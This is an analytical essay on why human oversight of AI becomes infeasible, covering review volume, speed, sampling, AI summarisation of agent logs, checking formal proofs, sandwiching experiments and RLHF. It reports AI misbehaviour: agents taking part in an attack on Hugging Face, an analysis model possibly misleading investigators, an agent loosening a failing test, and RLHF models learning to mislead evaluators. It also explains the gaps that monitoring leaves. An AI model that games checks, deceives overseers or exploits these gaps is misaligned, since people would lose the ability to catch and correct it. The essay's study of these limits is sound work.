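# When human oversight of advanced AI systems becomes infeasible

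## What is human oversight, and when does it count as infeasible?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system consists of people observing the system's work, judging it, and being able to change or stop it in time. Doctors practise it when they check a diagnosis that software proposes, and engineers do so when they review code that an AI system has written. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, that duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, watch for automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard or reverse the output when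 they see fit, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provision assumes that a person with the right tools can do these things. That is plausible for software that highlights suspect regions on a brain scan, but much less clear for systems that write large amounts of software or carry out research.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It involves both monitoring the system and intervening when necessary, so putting a person in front of a screen is not enough. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes someone responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

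### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and the available remedies. They also need self-control, which includes being able to keep paying attention, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. The first three together suffice for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

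A slightly different division is more convenient for working out when oversight fails in practice. An overseer needs usable evidence of what the system did, time to assess that evidence, the competence to judge it, and the power to change the outcome. Evidence and competence are both parts of epistemic access. Time is listed separately because an overseer who understands the problem only after the harm has happened cannot prevent it. Good intentions are not on the list because, although a careless overseer can fail even with all four requirements met, that is a problem for any kind of supervision.

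For example, a software company might use a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and acts over many steps without a person directing each one. The coding agent reads the company's code, edits files, runs tests and proposes a change. As it works, the underlying model writes a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working through a problem, before it answers or acts. An engineer then looks at the proposed change and approves or rejects it.

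A reviewer may lack evidence. If her screen shows the changed lines in the main program but not that the agent also loosened a test that kept failing, and nobody kept the chain of thought or the command log, she will probably approve the change because everything she can see looks right. This can happen even if she is an excellent engineer with a free afternoon. With the full record, she may still lack time. If she has eleven more changes to clear before a release that evening, she will skim. With enough time, she may lack expertise. If the change rewrites a piece of cryptography she has never studied, she can confirm little more than that the code is tidy and the tests pass. Finally, she may see that the change is wrong and reject it, but have no power to stop it because the release system has already shipped it. Sterz and colleagues call choices like this last one "pseudo-options", and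 a stop button that does not work is one of their examples.

In each of these versions, the company has the same record of a named engineer and her decision. Her approval or rejection has become a formality, but an auditor who only counted decisions would not notice.

The requirements can also affect one another. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. This evidence is modest because the results are self-reports and don't measure how well participants judged. But it is plausible that people who cannot change an outcome put less effort into understanding it.

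Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, are harsher about the coding case. Engineers can test AI-written changes to a complex system, and can sometimes formally prove that a change has certain properties. But Manheim and Homewood argue that real-time oversight of such changes is not meaningful, because even the system's active developers very often do not understand what a change will do. This seems too strong as a general claim, since reviewers of human-written code have the same limitation and still catch faults. It is still a good reason to ask what a human reviewer could see and understand before treating their approval as evidence of safety.

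They also suggest a crude measure for cases where nothing better exists: multiply the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the engineer's team examines half of all changes, spots 60 per cent of the serious faults in the changes it examines, and fixes 90 per cent of those in time. If faults are equally common in the changes that nobody examines, the team stops

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27,

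or 27 per cent of all serious faults. Shortage of time mostly lowers the first factor, poor evidence and missing competence lower the second, and lack of power lowers the third. Since the factors multiply, a team that is superb at spotting faults but can fix almost none of them still achieves almost nothing.

### When people look, and how often

People can oversee a system before deployment, during operation or after an incident. Before deployment, they test the system, attack it to find weaknesses and audit its design. This catches only the failures that somebody thought to look for. During operation, they watch and step in, which requires a person to understand and react faster than the harm unfolds. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for that, as Manheim and Homewood point out, so engineers set strict limits in advance instead. After an incident, people read logs, work out what happened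 and repair what they can. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment it discovers late, but many harms cannot be undone, and reviewing them can only help prevent the next one.

Oversight may also be split between different people. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance across many cases and eventually retrains it. The designer can notice patterns that aren't visible in any single report, but usually too late to help the first patients affected.

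While a system is operating, a person can either approve each action or supervise by exception. With approval, often called having a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to agree before it acts. With supervision by exception, or having a human on the loop, the system proceeds and a person steps in when an alarm sounds or something looks wrong. Pilots supervise automatic flight guidance this way, within set limits on altitude, speed and weather.

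Approval takes human time for every action. Supervision by exception saves most of that time, but it depends on whatever picks out the exceptions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes the difficulty with agents that learn by trial and error, which may try too many unsafe actions for people to check, or try them too fast for people to judge. Sending people only the risky actions helps if the agent can tell which ones are risky. When supervisors receive no alerts, they cannot tell from that alone whether all is well or a risky action was missed.

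### Infeasible is weaker than impossible

Oversight is infeasible when people cannot achieve it at the needed quality with the staff, time and money that somebody will actually spend on it. Infeasible oversight is much more common than impossible oversight, which no amount of effort would achieve.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of methods that train AI systems on people's judgements of their output, shows how oversight can be infeasible without being impossible. The information an evaluator needs may be available in principle to someone willing to do extensive research, but out of reach in practice. The survey classes mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable. It classes poor feedback on difficult tasks as fundamental when people would give it even with perfect information and extended time. Overseeing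 those tasks is closer to impossible, at least for those evaluators.

The quality of oversight needed depends on the stakes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) asks for formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where automated decisions are likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. Manheim and Homewood give a text adventure game as an example of a system that may not need oversight. So a system that nobody watches has not necessarily escaped oversight, because it may not have needed any.

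One could object to the reference to money that somebody will actually spend. If a company could hire reviewers but prefers not to, it has declined to pay for review, and calling review "infeasible" sounds like an excuse. I think the objection is right about who is to blame.

However, a dangerous error is just as likely to be missed whether an organization could not afford a reviewer or simply did not hire one. It is therefore worth asking in each case which resource ran short and who could have supplied it. More staff, better tools or a slower schedule may make the same oversight feasible again.

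### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) study AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight this process needs (oversight demand) and how much it gets. Oversight capacity is different from both, and refers to the expertise, labour and tools available for oversight. An organisation can have capacity but leave it unused because of cost or negligence.

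Separating missing capacity from unused capacity matters because the two have different remedies. Suppose a laboratory's AI systems produce a week of experiments that need 200 hours of careful review. The staff could provide 100 hours but provide only 60, which leaves a gap of 140 hours. Of that gap, 100 hours are missing capacity, which the laboratory could address by hiring, and 40 are unused capacity, which it could address immediately with its current staff.

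Hours are a poor unit for measuring oversight, since an hour from someone who cannot follow the work is worth little. Chan and colleagues look at changes in demand rather than its absolute level, because people disagree about how much productivity to give up for safety. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a similar gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them, and caution that neither has an agreed measure.

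Automation can widen the oversight gap by increasing the oversight needed and reducing the oversight achieved. More oversight is needed if AI systems make more errors than people, if they produce more code and decisions per day, or if faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. The oversight achieved can fall because the results are harder to understand, because fewer researchers remain to check them, or because those who remain give instructions without following the work.

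But automation can also narrow the gap. AI systems may come to make fewer errors than people. Their logs and chains of thought make their work easier to audit than a human colleague's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which few people would accept for themselves. Chan and colleagues compare this with high-level programming languages, which let developers write more complex software than they could in machine code and still have it behave roughly as intended. Researchers freed from routine work by automation could spend the time on oversight, or on making AI systems more capable, which would raise the demand for oversight again. Whether automation narrows or widens the gap overall is an empirical question, and Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking it.

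### Two problems called scalable oversight

Research on closing the gap often goes under the name "scalable oversight", which has covered two different problems.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described oversight as limited by human attention. In their running example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like to train it on a measure such as how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. The user could judge this well but does not have a few hours for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug scores well on that signal, even though the user would be unhappy after a full inspection. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for ways to train a system with few careful judgements, and suggested experiments in which it sees its reward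 on only a random 10 per cent of its attempts.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In one example, a group of people without medical training tries to get only appropriate medical advice from a language model. The model has absorbed more medical research than any single clinician, along with a good deal of debunked research and uninformed commentary, and the group is not allowed to consult doctors or the medical literature. The group can read every answer twice and still not know which ones are wrong, so the difficulty is not a shortage of attention.

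Doubling the budget would allow twice as many careful inspections, and the robot's designers would get a better robot. The people without medical training might also get better answers if they had twice as many hours, but they might only become more confident in bad ones. The boundary between the two cases is not completely sharp, since a layperson with enough years could study medicine. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate as sources of the problem. More staff and better sampling address the cost, but the complexity calls for a way to get trustworthy judgements from people who know less than the system.

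The second meaning is now the most common. It covers methods meant to let people, usually with AI help, supervise AI systems that outperform them at the task. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) uses the term even more narrowly, for weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, which does not require a person.

Five pressures can make human oversight infeasible. There may be too much work for the available attention, or the work may be beyond the checker's ability. Evidence can disappear, and skills can fade. Competition can also turn human researchers into the slow and costly part of AI development.

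## Can people keep up with the volume and speed of AI work?

A competent engineer who spends a full day on one AI-written change to a program can usually work out what it does and whether it is good enough to use, even if she doesn't know the best way to write it. But if her company's agents propose 400 such changes in a week, she can study only five of them at that pace, however competent she is.

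For much AI work, a company could probably understand any single action fully if it spent enough on the investigation. It has thousands of actions to oversee, however, so reviewers have little time for each one, and that time determines how subtle a fault they can find. Some actions may be too subtle to understand even if the company spent its whole budget on them, and for those it makes no practical difference whether people lack time or ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

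### How coverage falls

The share of items that people can review is

coverage = reviewer hours / (items × hours per item),

up to a maximum of 100 per cent.

Suppose ten reviewers each spend 30 hours a week on review, for a total of 300 hours. If 600 changes arrive each week and each takes half an hour to review, they can review every change. Now suppose output doubles every four months while the number of reviewers stays fixed. After a year, 4,800 changes arrive each week, and the reviewers can cover only 12.5 per cent of them. To review them all, the company would need 80 reviewers, or its ten reviewers would have to spend less than four minutes on each change.

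Four months is a fast doubling time. By comparison, a company discussed later in this section took a little over a year to roughly triple its output. With a fixed staff, that growth would have cut coverage to a third of its earlier level.

Reviewers under pressure can also look at every change more briefly, which keeps nominal coverage at 100 per cent but lowers the chance of detecting a fault in any one change. If most faults are visible within four minutes, like a missing test or a password left in a file, skimming everything is the better choice. But a reviewer may need to understand how a change interacts with the rest of the system before she can see a fault. If that takes the full half-hour, skimming 4,800 changes will find almost nothing, while reading 600 changes properly will find about an eighth of the faults.

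Automation can also reduce the hours available for review by leaving fewer people to check the work. Chan and colleagues add that rapid progress can put those people under time pressure and make them careless, so each hour of review is less effective.

### Speed is a separate problem

A team can have nearly enough hours to review AI work and still finish its reviews too late. If agents submit 300 changes a week and reviewers clear 240, the queue grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks it holds 600 changes, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for review. In the meantime, the agents either sit idle or continue without approval.

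Even a delay of seconds can matter when actions take effect immediately, because an agent may issue its next command before a person has finished reading the last one.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the oversight the EU's AI Act calls for is difficult in practice when agents act at superhuman speed and scale, including when several agents interact. An automatic shutdown works only for triggering events its designers foresaw. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none after an agent takes an irreversible action.

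A company could make its agents wait for human review, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such oversight is costly and undermines the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. The easiest way for the company to shorten the review queue is to send fewer things to it.

### What has happened to code review

Software development provides unusually good evidence on whether people can keep up with AI work, because programmers' tools record who reviewed what. A programmer proposes a change in a pull request. Colleagues can review it and comment on particular lines, and then somebody merges it into the main program or closes it.

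Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests (proposed code changes) on the code-sharing platform GitHub from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when none of their methods detected AI-written changes, with October 2025 to June 2026. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose by 183 per cent between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

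Output rose by 202 per cent among contributors with detected AI use. It also more than doubled among the others, many of whom probably used AI too, since detection relies on traces that some tools never leave. Such traces appeared in 17 per cent of pull requests in the second quarter of 2026, so the share involving AI was at least that high.

Among merged changes where Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI use, the share with at least one review by another person stayed near 80 per cent. But reviewers left far fewer comments per line. In early 2024 they left 3.96 comments per thousand changed lines. By June 2026 they left 1.44 on AI-assisted changes (36 per cent of the earlier rate) and 1.82 on other changes (46 per cent).

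The monthly counts behind these figures make the decline look less like neglect. In early 2024, reviewed changes averaged about 370 lines and 1.45 comments. In June 2026, reviewed changes without detected AI use averaged about 600 lines and 1.1 comments. Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, and the rest of the decline came from changes getting bigger. Excluding the accounts with the highest output, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments per month as in early 2024, on nearly five times as much code. Some of that growth came from newly active projects, but people still seem to have been reviewing more and falling behind.

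Comments are only a proxy for attention. A careful reader may have nothing to say, and automated reviewers may now catch mistakes that people used to point out. Bodkin and colleagues also count machine-generated files as code, which few people would comment on line by line. They studied only open-source projects, so practice inside AI companies could be better or worse.

Bodkin and colleagues found only weak evidence that people approve AI work without reviewing it. In most months, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of others, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. Weighting projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests removes the gap, so a few very busy projects probably produce it.

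The loss of coverage is clearer among the busiest accounts. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 but only a fifth in June 2026, while the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. Among projects active throughout, the review rate fell much less, to around 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this work was AI-written, so the figures are evidence about volume, not about AI as such.

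*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company's records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It reached the target in the tenth month. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level and the number of people reviewing them to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

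The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written human comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent, and approvals without comment stayed at around half.

Because the total number of changes had tripled, the number with a written human comment rose even though the percentage fell. On a rough calculation, it rose about 1.7-fold, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, so careful review seems to have grown only about as fast as the company found people to do it. Meanwhile, the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

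Delays grew as well. After the target was announced, AI-authored changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same authors. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which avoided the wait because no human reviewed them.

Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change was merged, its author was no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

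Much of the lost review may never have found serious faults, or the automated reviewers may have found them just as well. But faults may also have gone unnoticed. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality once approval has become easier to get. Reverts are better evidence, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, so less attention could also mean fewer reverts. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly collapse. Their measures miss incidents, undiscovered defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain.

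This trade-off may be acceptable for ordinary business software, where a company can repair most faults later. It is much riskier in AI laboratories, where AI already writes most of the new code. Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where it may be undetectable, and that removing it means retraining the model.

### What a random sample can find

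A company doesn't have to read everything to learn whether its AI systems do good work. It can check a random sample.

If a fraction f of all items is faulty, a randomly chosen item is sound with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen items are all sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty item is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With a fault rate of 25 per cent and 17 checks, the formula gives 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or just over 99 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues use it to plan their proposed comprehension audits, in which developers must explain AI-assisted work to an independent auditor. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last two apply the formula to rarer faults.

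| Share of items that are faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The formula does not include the total number of items, so seventeen checks are as informative for a million items as for a thousand, and growth in volume hardly matters for common faults. Finding one common fault is also very useful, because the company then knows there are others and can fix whatever is producing them.

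Random checks are much less useful for catching a single rare disaster. Suppose one change among 10,000 would be catastrophic and the rest are harmless. Reviewers who check 90 changes at random have a 0.9 per cent chance of including it. For a 99 per cent chance, they would have to read 9,900 changes, which is the workload that sampling was meant to avoid. With no similar cases to warn them, they have to find that particular change before it does its damage.

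Checking a sample can also miss many faults. If the company checks 90 changes at random and finds no faults, it can be 95 per cent confident that the fault rate is below about 3.3 per cent. Among 10,000 changes, up to about 330 could still be faulty.

These figures hold only if a reviewer recognises every fault she looks at. If she catches only 60 per cent of them, a 5 per cent fault rate is effectively 3 per cent, and she needs 152 checks instead of 90 for a 99 per cent chance of finding one. The checks also have to be independent. Ten changes from the same agent run may all contain the same mistake, and then reading all ten reveals little more than reading one.

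Reviewers can do better than random sampling by reading the riskiest changes first, such as those to security code. Suppose a filter ranks the 10,000 changes by risk and places the catastrophic one in the top hundred four times out of five. Reviewers who read those hundred then have at most an 80 per cent chance of catching it, compared with 1 per cent for a random hundred. But like any supervision by exception, this depends on the filter's accuracy, and it is hard to know how often a filter will miss a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

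### Can AI do the reading?

People could have AI systems read everything and report back, instead of choosing what to read themselves. One model might condense a week of agent activity into two pages, while cheap monitors pass doubtful cases to more capable ones. Lermen (2026) thinks in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that oversight of automated research will need this kind of compression, and estimates how much.

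Lermen imagines 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about 10¹² tokens a day in total. A thousand human researchers, each reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would read about 6 × 10⁸ words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. If a token counts as a word, the AI researchers write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read.

Lermen assumes that the number of agents grows in proportion to the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. If there are still a thousand readers, the ratio of agents to readers would rise from about 10,000 to 1 in September 2026 to about a million to 1 in September 2030.

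These numbers are rough, because the token rate comes from one model running on very fast hardware and Lermen assumes that the computers are hardly ever idle. More importantly, nobody needs to read every token. A head of department doesn't read every note her researchers write, and much of what an agent writes is false starts and routine output.

Suppose people need to read only one token in a thousand, which is a very generous assumption. The ratio is still 10 to 1 at the start and about 1,000 to 1 four years later. With capacity doubling every seven months, each tenfold cut in what people need to read delays the problem by a little under two years. People also can't realistically check code or a proof at 250 words a minute.

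At a compression ratio of 10,000 to 1, a 500-word summary covers five million words. Just reading the original to check the summary would take one person more than eight working weeks. At a million to one, it would take about 16 years.

So people would have to take most of each summary on trust. Omissions are more worrying than mistakes, because a reader can look up a false claim but can't see what a summary has left out. Suppose summaries pass through four layers, each of which shortens the text tenfold and keeps 95 per cent of the important events it receives. About 81 per cent of the important events reach the person at the top, and she cannot tell from her summary what the others were.

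She could check a few passages against the original logs. This is sampling again, so it would expose a summariser that often gets things wrong but would probably miss a single important omission.

An investigation in August 2026 showed that AI summaries can still be far better than nothing. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI agents behaved during an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI gave them 1.2 million message-board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions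 of tokens long.

If the transcripts averaged only a million words each, one person would need about 42 years to read them at Lermen's pace. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which also needed checking. The reports were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Short extracts from the transcripts made little sense without a lot of context, so spot checks were slow. Wijk and colleagues say they had to defer substantially to the AI agents. They discovered some of the agents' errors only after some time, and expect that others remain. They found that the model doing the analysis often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The same model had taken part in the incident, and they could not rule out that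 it had misled them on purpose.

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But they say that without AI help, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

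## Can a person check work that they could not have done?

More time might have solved most of the problems in the Hugging Face investigation, but it helps less when the work is beyond the checker's ability. Checking can take less skill than producing, depending on the kind of work. For example, someone who could never repair a car can still tell whether it starts.

### Where checking is easy

Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries dividing by the prime numbers in order, she needs 23 divisions to reach the answer, 83 × 97. Anyone who is given the two factors can confirm them with one multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician, a computer or a lucky guess. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets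 ordinary computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

Checking is easy here because the question is precise and the answer contains everything the checker needs. For the same reasons, it is easy to check that a school timetable has no clashes, or that a repaired program no longer crashes on a known input.

A person can check a mathematical proof they could not have written if it is in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. An ordinary proof skips steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to spell them out. A small program at the core of Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow from the rules. The reader has to trust that program but not the proof's author.

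Anthropic's note on *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its AI model Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Very few people could have written the proof, but anyone who remembers school algebra can read the theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

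### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

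Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, that leaves roughly 215 for people to check. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

Errors came to light within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable,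 but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Few people are qualified to look for errors in mathematical research. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his own specialty and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even specialists could not understand some of the papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The mathematician also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof has no quick way to tell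 which model is wrong.

The claim that checking is easier than producing usually assumes that the same worker does both. An overseer has to compare the effort a person needs to check work with the effort an AI system needs to produce it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that major results typically need months or years of expert review before mathematicians accept them. Where there is no formal proof, a few hours of computing can therefore create months of checking for the small number of people able to do it.

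Publishing more formal proofs would reduce that work, and OpenAI says it will keep adding them. In August it published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. Much of the October backlog may therefore exist because nobody had yet formalised the proofs, not because a computer couldn't check them.

### What a formal proof leaves to the reader

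Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. A person still has to check that the statement is the one they wanted.

A company might ask for a sorting program and a formal proof that it works. An engineer writes the requirement as "the output is in increasing order", but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. A computer checking the proof would accept it. This omission is easy to spot, but a realistic specification may run to many pages, and a mistake in any definition can make the proof guarantee less than it appears to.

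In research mathematics, someone who does not understand the subject cannot always tell whether a problem has been stated correctly. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but a formal statement about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, needs correct definitions of the equations, the permitted starting conditions and what counts as a solution.

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The result is therefore probably sound, but mathematicians who read the paper to learn why it is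 true are relying on an argument that Lean has not checked.

Formal proof is still a large improvement. Checking a few pages of definitions takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument, and more people can do it.

### Where checking is as hard as the work

The requirement can also be wrong even when it is stated precisely. Suppose a clinic asks an AI system to order its patients so that the average wait is as short as possible. Three patients need 10, 20 and 60 minutes of treatment. If the doctor sees them in that order, they wait 0, 10 and 30 minutes, an average of just over 13, and it is easy to prove that no other order gives a shorter average. But if the third patient is having a heart attack, this schedule treats her last. Comparing the schedule with the request would not reveal the problem, because the request itself was bad, so the checker has to know something about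 medicine.

Missing considerations are hard to check for a different reason. Suppose an AI system reviews the design of a chemical plant and lists 12 ways it could fail. An engineer can follow each explanation and confirm it. To confirm that there is no thirteenth, she would have to search for it herself, and if she could do that reliably, she would have had little need for the list. But if somebody points out a thirteenth failure, she can check it easily. This is one reason to have a second AI system look for faults in the first one's work, as in debate, where two systems argue opposite sides before a judge.

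Some claims can be settled only by later evidence. An engineer can check the calculations for a sea wall, but whether it lasts 50 years depends on future storms, so she relies on experience with similar walls. Developers have much less experience to rely on if an AI system proposes a training method meant to keep much more capable models honest. They can test the method on today's models, but those tests may not predict how later models behave, and once those models exist, a failure may be hard to reverse.

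### Testing non-experts with a better-informed assistant

An experimenter who wants to measure how well people judge work beyond their own ability needs to know the right answers. In sandwiching, a method that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, experts supply them. The experimenter chooses a task at which a model is better than the participants but worse than the experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, as experts would have to do with a system more capable than they are. Afterwards the experts grade the results.

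Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022, using existing answer keys instead of live experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes.

| Percentage of correct answers | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
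|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Participants with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Weighted vote of four participants with the model | 78 | 86 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

Participants working with the model did better than the model alone or people without it, partly because they turned hard judgements into easy checks. For instance, they asked the model to quote the passage that supported its answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. On the exam questions, they asked about each answer separately, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model contradicted itself.

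Participants also became overconfident. With the model's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54 to 80 per cent, while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 per cent. Group votes at the highest level of confidence were still wrong 19 per cent of the time on exam questions and 12 per cent on story questions. An overseer who approved every answer she felt certain about would have missed these errors.

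Only ten people took part in the experiment, five on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each group for doing better unaided than the model. Participants saw the correct answer after every question so that they could learn which strategies worked, whereas overseers of real AI work often never find out whether they were right.

Sandwiching cannot directly test oversight above expert level, because somebody has to know the right answers. A method that helps laypeople supervise a model with nearly expert knowledge might also help experts supervise a model that knows much more than they do, but the experiment cannot show that it would. A failure would be more informative, because if laypeople could not supervise a model whose mistakes experts could easily see, there would be little reason to trust the same method with a stronger system. The exam questions also stop being useful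 as models improve, and leading models have since passed the estimated expert score of 90 per cent.

### When answers become more convincing but not more correct

The 2022 model made many mistakes that an attentive person could catch, but training can change which mistakes remain. If developers reward a model whenever people approve of its output, a wrong answer that people accept receives the same reward as a right one.

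Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model on an automatic stand-in for people's ratings. They used it to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code.

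Evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs that evaluators accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent. For wrong answers about the passages, the share rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward and from 47 to 70 per cent with another.

This makes an approval worth less. Suppose half of all programs are correct and evaluators approve 80 per cent of those. If they also approve 30 per cent of the wrong ones, then

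(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73,

so 73 per cent of approved programs are correct. If they approve 48 per cent of the wrong ones, the figure falls to about 63 per cent, though the programs are no worse than before.

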